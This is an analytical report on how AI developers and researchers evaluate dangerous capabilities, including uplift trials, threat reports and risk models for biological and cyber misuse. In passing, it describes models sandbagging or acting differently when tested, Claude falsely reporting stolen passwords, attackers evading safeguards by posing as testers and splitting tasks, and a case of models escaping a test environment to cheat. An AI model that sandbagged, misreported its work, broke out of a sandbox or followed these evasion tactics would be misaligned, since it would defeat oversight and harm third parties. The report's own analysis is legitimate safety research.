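Developers must assume that they have elicited the model's abilities well. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend this assumption by giving testers advantages that users won't have, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without refusal training. If well-equipped testers fail, users with less access probably will too, at least until somebody invents a better technique. The assumption is harder to defend for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because testers have to get close to the limit of what the model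 could do, and they may not know the best methods.

Testers also rarely attempt the real task, since nobody should attack a hospital or build a weapon to see whether a model can help. They use proxy tasks instead. Failing a proxy is evidence of safety only if the proxy is a necessary step:

If causing the harm requires passing the proxy, then a model that can't pass the proxy can't cause the harm.

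Suppose the institute tests whether M can write an exploit for the server, and M can't. M might still get the password without an exploit, by sending an employee a convincing email. In Duvenaud's more extreme example, a model that could guess your password just by looking at you would be frightening, but a model that can't may still be dangerous. When success at a task would be alarming, failure is often useless as evidence of safety. To rule out danger, testers need fairly easy tasks that every route to the harm requires.

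The test prompts may also differ from real attacks in deployment. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Without reason to think that they do, zero successes in testing sets no upper bound on the rate of harm in deployment.

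Finally, a model may underperform on purpose, or behave differently because it has noticed it is being tested. If M held back in every trial for the same reason, 100 failures would be no more informative than one. A positive control may not reveal the problem, because the reference model might not hold back. UK AISI says developers who argue that a model is incapable should include evidence against both deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation.

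### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers often summarize this uncertainty by saying that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did in August 2026 before it concluded that Astra was Critical. It sounds like a possibility claim, but it doesn't require that any trial succeeded. It describes the developer's evidence. Let C mean that the model has reached the threshold, E the evidence, and ε the largest chance of C that the developer will tolerate. Then

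"We can rule out C" means Pr(C | E) < ε.

"We cannot rule out C" means Pr(C | E) ≥ ε.

If ε is 1%, the second statement is true whether the probability is 2% or 90%. It is probably also true of a developer that has run no tests. Readers therefore need to know what the developer tried and how close the results came.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need". The relevant threshold, an earlier version of the weapons threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, the policy in force in 2025 required the stronger protections for any model that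 the company hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

In the system card, Anthropic divided its tests into "rule-out" evaluations, which a model must fail for the company to conclude that the model is below a threshold, and harder "rule-in" evaluations, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. An uplift of up to 2.8 times would have kept the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times would have meant significant additional risk. People with Opus 4 scored 63%, and people with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

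Opus 4's uplift was below the threshold of 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3. This was reasonable, because each group had only 8 to 10 people and both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. With the averages at opposite ends of their margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times, though these extremes are unlikely. Opus 4 also scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where scores below 50% would have counted towards ruling ASL-3 out and scores above 80% towards ruling it in.

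The card also included a real null result. No model managed to design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The test covered ten pathogens. If each had been one independent trial, zero successes would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%.

### Acting on it, and the complaint that nobody can refute it

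The case for acting is the same as it was for Astra, that one mistake would cost much more than the other. Kaur turns this into a standard decision rule. If releasing a dangerous model would cost L times as much as an unnecessary precaution, the precaution is worth taking when

Pr(C | E) > 1 / (1 + L)

If L is 100, a developer who can't get the probability below about 1% should act even if the model is probably safe. Anthropic also wanted the protections working before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests weren't strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" because the tests left the danger plausible.

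The same rule limits which precautions "we cannot rule it out" can justify. ASL-3 added filters that would sometimes block legitimate requests, mostly in a narrow area of biology, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If a precaution is half as bad as the harm it might prevent, L is 2 and the probability has to be above 33%, so "we cannot rule it out" is far from enough to justify it.

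People often complain that nobody can refute a statement that a developer "can't rule out" a capability. According to a textbook from the French AI safety center CeSIA, tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't conclusively prove that it doesn't. If ruling out a capability requires proof, no developer can ever do it, so "can't rule out" is true of every model and gives no information about any of them.

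Anthropic used a weaker standard, and some models met it. Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was released alongside Opus 4, and ruled out the next level, ASL-4, for both models. So the statement about Opus 4 could have turned out false. But the standard was partly a matter of judgment. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, above the 50% line for ruling out ASL-3. Anthropic ruled it out anyway, based on Sonnet 4's lower uplift (1.70 times) and on experts who found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. The uplift figure came from an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

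The complaint that "cannot rule out" can't be refuted gets stronger as models improve. Epoch AI points out that a low score on these benchmarks is a good sign, but a high score is ambiguous. Expert virologists average 22.1% on one of the tests Anthropic used, and even Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, had beaten them, so that test could no longer be used to rule anything out. UK AISI says that confidence in an argument from inability should fall as results approach the threshold. A developer whose model passes all the easy tests, and which hasn't yet built hard ones, will keep saying "cannot rule out" whatever the model can do. The statement can be refuted only if the developer names a test the model could still fail and says what result would lead the developer to withdraw the precaution.

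## Controlled trials with people: what a user gains from a model

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about helping novices, and Anthropic's weapons threshold is about helping people with basic technical training. A model's own success rate doesn't measure either kind of help, because a user has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do whatever the model can't. The user might also have succeeded without the model.

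A person using a model can do worse or better than a model alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several leading models from 2025. On a molecular biology test, the novices scored 25% with the models' help, while models alone scored 49%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 28% with help, while the best model alone scored 21%.

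### How a trial measures uplift

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. Suppose the invented institute recruits 200 volunteers for a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to use M and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results is probably due to M. The control group has the internet because a real attacker would have it too. Without it, the trial would attribute to M some of the benefit of facts that anyone could find with a search engine.

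The graders don't know which group the work came from, but the volunteers know which group they are in because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Knowing this may affect how hard they try.

If a share p₁ of the people with the model succeed, and a share p₀ of the control group, then

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ / p₀

The two can give very different impressions:

| Internet only | With the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
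|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 times | 0.3 points | 3 |
| 20% | 80% | 4 times | 60 points | 600 |

"Four times as likely to succeed" is true in both rows. The uplift would also be much harder for a trial to detect in the first row. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the institute would need about 4,300 people per group in the first case and about ten in the second. A trial of affordable size can therefore miss a fourfold increase if hardly anyone completes the task.

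Some reports use a third measure, the odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The odds ratio is close to the relative uplift when success is rare, but in the second row it is 16. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% with models, which is about three and a half times as high, or 12 points higher.

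### Attack plans on paper

The first well-known trials asked people to plan a biological attack without carrying out any of it. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the research organization RAND, published one with 36 participants in January 2024. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than plans made with only the internet, and plans made with another scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the results partly reflect the models' safeguards.

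OpenAI's trial, published the same month, had 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant. Both trials tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

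Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argued that the situation had changed with newer models. Its main evidence was the trial of Claude Opus 4, in which participants scored 63% with the model and 25% without it. These scores are average marks on a rubric, not success rates. Participants had up to two days, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. According to Anthropic, every plan contained critical failures. If success means a plan without critical failures, nobody in either group succeeded, and the relative uplift is undefined because it would require dividing zero by zero.

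The marks still matter, since a plan that scores 63% probably needs less repair than one that scores 25%, and a real attacker could spend longer than two days on it. But the control group's score of 25% limited the relative measure. Even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high, so the trial could hardly have shown the uplift of 5 times that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

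In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial with more highly trained people, biologists with PhDs, who had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. Anthropic found their protocols significantly better than those of six biologists with only the internet, but none was complete, and the best had two critical failures. The model averaged 4.0 in five runs without a biologist, so the biologists may have added little.

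Small groups also make it hard to compare models. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while ten using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The newer model was not necessarily worse, since the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

In June, Anthropic reported "significant uplift" in a chemistry trial that compared seven PhD chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, all seven would outscore all three by chance in about one in 120 such trials. A trial this small can therefore provide convincing evidence of some uplift, but only a rough estimate of its size.

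Anthropic also ran an exercise in which every team had the model but the teams' expertise varied. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI and had to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic considered this its strongest sign that the model could replace scarce experts. But teams with general biologists would take the top two places 20% of the time even if expertise made no difference, so the result is weak evidence that they have an advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out marginally ahead. The two exercises suggest that the gap between generalists and specialists is small when both have the model. Neither exercise measures uplift, because no team worked without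 the model.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. They randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without models on long coding and design tasks. Another ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models.

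The model users did better on seven of the eight. On a virology test, they scored 28% and the control group 5%. Experts without AI scored 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The novices' scores on this test also come from only ten people.

On the eighth set, a long virology design task, the control group scored 58% and the model users 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they think this removed the need to find the right source, which is where models help most. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. Even so, the result illustrates that uplift depends on what the control group has.

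Safeguards did little to hold the novices back. About 90% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

### Novices in a laboratory

The long laboratory trial that Anthropic helped fund took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person randomized trial on AI and biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a list of goals and an inventory of materials, but no protocols or teachers. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

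The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus. Two couriers collected their samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the graders couldn't tell which group a sample came from. Because of this, Hong and colleagues still didn't know who had been in which group when they lowered the standard for completing one task after the trial had ended.

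Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7.

The trial detected no uplift, but it doesn't show that the models gave none. Its results are compatible with a model cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

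The interval is still evidence against large effects. If the models had made novices five or ten times as likely to finish, the trial would probably have shown it. The upper end is slightly below 2.8 times, the level up to which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable. Mid-2025 models probably didn't increase novices' completion rate more than about 2.6 times, and may not have increased it at all.

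Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference is significant among people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others partly undoes the randomization. The people with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because someone ahead at one step will tend to be ahead at the next.

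A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a confirmed result.

A task can also be too easy to reveal uplift. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot that tested eight people on basic protocols. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, so the model had little room to help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The results suggested uplift but were not statistically significant.

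### Why written and laboratory tasks disagree

A novice can get full marks on a written test by copying a correct answer from the model without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice still has to handle the materials and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps.

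In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis from November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models' advice was often wrong, so the novices' lack of skill does not fully explain their failures. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. By the original count, 56 people with models had requested the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, so bench work looked like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

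The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% by the original count. The 29 may also have been the more able participants. If so, the others would have done worse at the bench even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

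Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim, since more than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But fewer than 10% of each group completed all three core tasks, so inexperience remained a serious obstacle to the harder work, at least within eight weeks.

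### Trials with hackers

Meta's cyber trial, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), had a weaker design than the best biological trials. Its 62 volunteers were all Meta employees, and half were security experts. They spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. Comparing each person's two results controls for differences in skill between people, but everyone had the model second, so the results could also have changed because of practice, tiredness or a harder second challenge. Giving half of the volunteers the model first would have removed most of this problem.

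Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a novice who used AI agents in hacking contests. The case study suggests that the agents made it easier to get started, but it had no control group, so it can't measure how much easier.

Trials with people may matter less in cybersecurity than in biology. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the models took over the network without human help, so a novice who could set up the same tools might do about as well as the model alone. Trials with people are still needed for attacks in which the person does much of the work, such as choosing a target or deceiving an employee.

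### From volunteers to attackers

A measured uplift is a frequency claim about volunteers under test conditions, and both the volunteers and the conditions differ from those in a real attack. Volunteers have no wish to hurt anyone, and most are paid by the hour. A determined attacker might persist for years, spend more money and ask an expert for help, none of which Active Site's trial allowed. An attacker might also be less able than the trial's participants, most of whom were undergraduates. The Los Alamos study says that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit.

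The tasks also cover only part of what a real attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. The success rate for a whole project would probably be lower than for the separate tasks, with or without a model. The relative uplift could be larger or smaller, depending on whether models help more with the missing steps than with the tested ones.

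Models also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after their trial ended, and every model they had tested was out of date by the end of the year. The Frontier Model Forum points out that trials with people also take more time and expert labor than benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed such a trial at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic says it may now skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

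Even a perfect trial would leave out how many people attempt the harm. If N₀ people a year would try without the model and N₁ people try once they have it, then

expected extra successes per year = N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

Suppose ten people try each year and the model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.4%. The expected number of successes rises from one in 100 years to one in 25. If the model also encourages another 40 people to try, it rises to one in five years, which is a twentyfold increase even though the model's relative uplift is four. A trial can't measure how many people would try without the model (N₀) or with it (N₁), because every volunteer has agreed to try.

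## Misuse records, forecasts and risk models: how likely harm is

Evidence about real attackers has to come from outside the laboratory. Developers catch some of them on their own platforms and publish threat reports about the accounts they ban. These reports are the closest thing to direct observation of misuse, but they lack most of the information needed to work out how often it happens. Forecasters and risk modelers try to estimate that frequency instead.

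### What developers have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored operators. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and approved the most sensitive steps. Claude mapped the networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

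Researchers running a laboratory demonstration assume an attacker, access to the model and a victim. In this case, a group that wanted to carry out the attack got past the safeguards and broke into organizations that hadn't agreed to a test. This shows that all three conditions can occur together outside the laboratory.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. That is a share of the labor, not a success rate, and it would be the same if every attack had failed. Anthropic's statement that the campaign succeeded against "a handful" of about 30 targets looks more like a frequency claim. If "a handful" means five, the success rate was about 17%. But this rate comes from one well-resourced group that used its own software and chose its own targets, and other groups might do much better or worse. Claude's own reports would also have been an unreliable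 way to count successes, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and a wider range of attackers. A Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its operations, targeted more than 20 organizations and took email records from at least eight. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In Yemen, a cell used Claude to write guidance software for weapons and test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since the cell was using Claude within hours to work out why.

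In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker the company had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. Google's threat analysts published another report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in November. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that they had found an exposed server hosting exploit_agent, a system that analyzes software updates to identify the flaws they fix, then attacks computers that haven't installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, so some of the operator's intrusions had evidently succeeded, but Google didn't disclose how many organizations the system had breached.

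It is sometimes hard to tell how much the AI contributed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian influence campaign that used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center recruited local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for and who produced much of its published material themselves.

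Anthropic's five biological cases are weaker evidence of misuse. They involve working scientists who got around the company's regional restrictions to do research that could help with either medicines or weapons, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One scientist was planning bird flu experiments with help from two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that help to be mostly clerical.

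Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is closer to a rate than anything else in the threat reports, because it covers a specific period and population. But it counts research projects, perhaps none of which was a weapons project.

### Why a list of cases doesn't give a rate

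To calculate a success rate from these cases, a reader would need to know how many people tried. Anthropic warns that its examples "aren't typical misuse" because it picked the most notable ones. An attacker who asked a few questions, got nowhere and gave up wouldn't appear in the report.

The number of successes is uncertain too, since developers don't know how much they miss. If a developer catches 50 groups misusing its model in a year, the total could be 100 if it catches half of them, or 1,000 if it catches one in twenty. Each company also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI pointed out in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer.

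Trends in misuse records can reflect changes in detection as well as changes in misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They think attackers are moving towards riskier activities, such as stealing data from inside a network, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

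A change in detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose half of all malicious accounts were medium risk or higher throughout the year, and Anthropic always caught 20% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 10% of the riskier accounts in the first half and 25% in the second, their share of the accounts it caught would have risen from 33% to 56% with no change in what attackers were doing. The 832 accounts were also filtered by whether Anthropic had enough detail to classify the techniques.

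Guru and colleagues' risk scores aren't probabilities. Each score adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that working malware with no known victim would still score high. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but as they explain, the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

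Even a complete list of successful attacks wouldn't show how many of them AI caused. If attackers with AI breach 40 companies and would have breached 30 without it, AI caused ten of the breaches, but a threat report would count all 40. The Chinese campaign relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and a state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of its targets without Claude, though more slowly. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a much larger scale. The larger scale may add many victims, but nobody has a control group of attackers without AI to show how many.

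### The argument from no catastrophe

Some people find the record reassuring because nothing worse has happened. In June 2026, Epoch AI discussed an argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Claude Mythos Preview. The argument was that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without leading to a cyber catastrophe.

Epoch AI disputes the comparison. Apart from the confusion between versions of Mythos Preview, many of the benchmarks were so easy that they could not distinguish the two models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

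Even if the two models had been equally capable, two months without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about how dangerous the release was. Suppose one hypothesis is that the release creates a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and another is that it creates a 10% chance. The probability of two months without a catastrophe is 99.8% under the first and 98.3% under the second, so a reader who started with even odds should lower the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis only from 50% to 49.6%. Halving the odds would take more than seven years without a catastrophe, and by then the model would be long out of date.

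The argument is stronger against bolder predictions. Someone who gave a 90% chance of catastrophe within two months of the release should have changed their mind. The argument would also be stronger for common harms, because a model that doubled the number of ordinary break-ins should produce a visible rise within months.

It would still be hard to tell what caused such a rise. Epoch AI found that in May 2026, just after Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 262% above its 2025 level. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a surge in spending on finding flaws, since Anthropic's program included up to $100 million in credits.

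A period without recorded misuse is also evidence about a model as released, with its safeguards and limits on access. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models up to August 2026. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed something. None of these explanations implies that the models lack the ability to help with cyberattacks.

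### The chain from attackers to harm

If observation can't supply a probability, the alternative is to build one from parts. Let A be the number of people or groups with a motive, a the share of them who attempt the harm in a given year, r the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c the share of successes that go on to cause the harm. If each attempter tries once and the attempts are independent, then

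N = A × a

Pr(H) = 1 − (1 − r × c)^N

Suppose 1,000 people have the motive and 1% of them try, so N is ten. A new model raises each attempter's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%:

| | Success rate 0.1% | Success rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every success causes harm | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| One success in ten causes harm | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The model makes harm about ten times as likely in both rows. But the probability rises by almost nine percentage points in the first row and by less than one in the second, because a further step there stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it.

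Repeated trials and uplift trials are evidence about r. Threat reports show that N isn't zero, at least for cyberattacks. Evidence about c is often the hardest to find, and it differs between kinds of harm. CSIS points out that a model can write propaganda without supplying an audience, and give laboratory guidance without supplying the biological materials.

The formula also assumes one attempt per person. If each of the ten tries five times, there are 50 attempts, and the chance of harm in the first row rises from about 5% without the model to 39.5% with it. These estimates are too high if people fail for the same reason each time.

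Safeguards can reduce risk by less than the share of attempters they block, because those attempters may switch to another model or carry on without AI. Suppose safeguards block nine of the ten attempters. If all nine gave up, the average success rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%. But if half of them switch to a weaker model that gives them a 0.5% chance, and the rest carry on without AI at the old rate of 0.1%, the average is 0.37%, and the chance of harm in the first row is 3.6% instead of 1%. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the developers of a platform for researchers built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

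A risk model that treats attackers as independent will underestimate the chance of several successful attacks in the same year if the attackers' success depends on a shared cause. Suppose ten attackers each have a 1% chance of success in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% and the chance of two or more is 0.4%. Now suppose none of them can succeed unless somebody publishes a reliable way round the safeguards, which has a 10% chance of happening that year, and that each attacker then has a 10% chance of success. Each attacker's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 6.5% and the chance of two or more rises to 2.6%.

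The chain covers only misuse, but some harm doesn't start with an attacker. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to find information that would help them cheat. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so A was zero.

### What forecasters expect

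Researchers can estimate a probability without measuring every link by asking people who know the subject. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The main question in its study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was how likely humans are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute also asked how the answer would change if language models had certain capabilities, or if governments and developers adopted certain protections.

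*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if models had several hypothetical capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This is harder than beating the average virologist, which models had already done.

The 1.5% figure is a probability claim, unlike a benchmark score, and the period it covers matters a great deal. If the annual risk stayed the same for a decade, the risk over the whole decade would be about 3% at 0.3% a year and about 14% at 1.5% a year.

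Some of the increase may come from causes other than better language models. If language models matched top virologists, biological design tools would probably be better too, and experts would take that into account in their forecasts. The fivefold increase is also the ratio of two medians, which may differ from the increase a typical expert predicted. A median doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed. It could be 1.5% whether every expert answered 1.5% or their answers ranged from 0.01% to 20%.

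Nobody can check such forecasts by waiting, because an epidemic with a 0.3% annual chance happens on average about once in 333 years. If none occurred, it would take about 190 years for the odds favoring an annual chance of 0.3% over one of 1.5% to grow tenfold.

The institute therefore tested its forecasters on a question that would be settled sooner. Active Site told it about the eight-week laboratory trial with novices in August 2025, and the institute asked the forecasters to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reported that the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' other answers more weight, though skill at predicting a trial of novices may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

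After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028, and the range of their forecasts became notably narrower. The results probably explain part of this narrowing, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and some may have moved toward them.

In another conditional forecast, the most useful one for the risk chain, the forecasters predicted that the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. On the simplest reading, they think people like these novices account for about a quarter of the present risk, since multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total. They may instead think that novices account for more of the risk but that later steps would cancel much of the models' help. Either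 way, they don't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift in the laboratory.

### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

The nonprofit SaferAI estimates each link of the chain separately. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, each with the same four factors:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

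To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. They used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers with little or no AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

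Small increases in several factors can greatly increase expected damage because the factors multiply. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 25 groups, eight attempts, 6% and $1.2 million, the expected damage is $14.4 million, which is 3.6 times as much, although none of the four factors has doubled.

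Murray and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The best models available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. A model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk considerably further.

The estimates for one scenario came from nine cybersecurity experts, who gave two rounds of answers with a discussion in between (a Delphi study). For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario with human estimates, the models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but their estimates of increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much smaller. Their uncertainty ranges were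 also narrower. The models' estimates may therefore be too low in the other scenarios, and the narrower ranges aren't a sign of better information.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which developers most need to assess.

Models have also begun to saturate the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, and by June 2026 Epoch AI considered that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench. One of the two indicators had therefore reached its hypothetical endpoint. Cybench can no longer distinguish between models at this level, so a risk model that relies on it would assign them all the same risk unless another indicator separated them.

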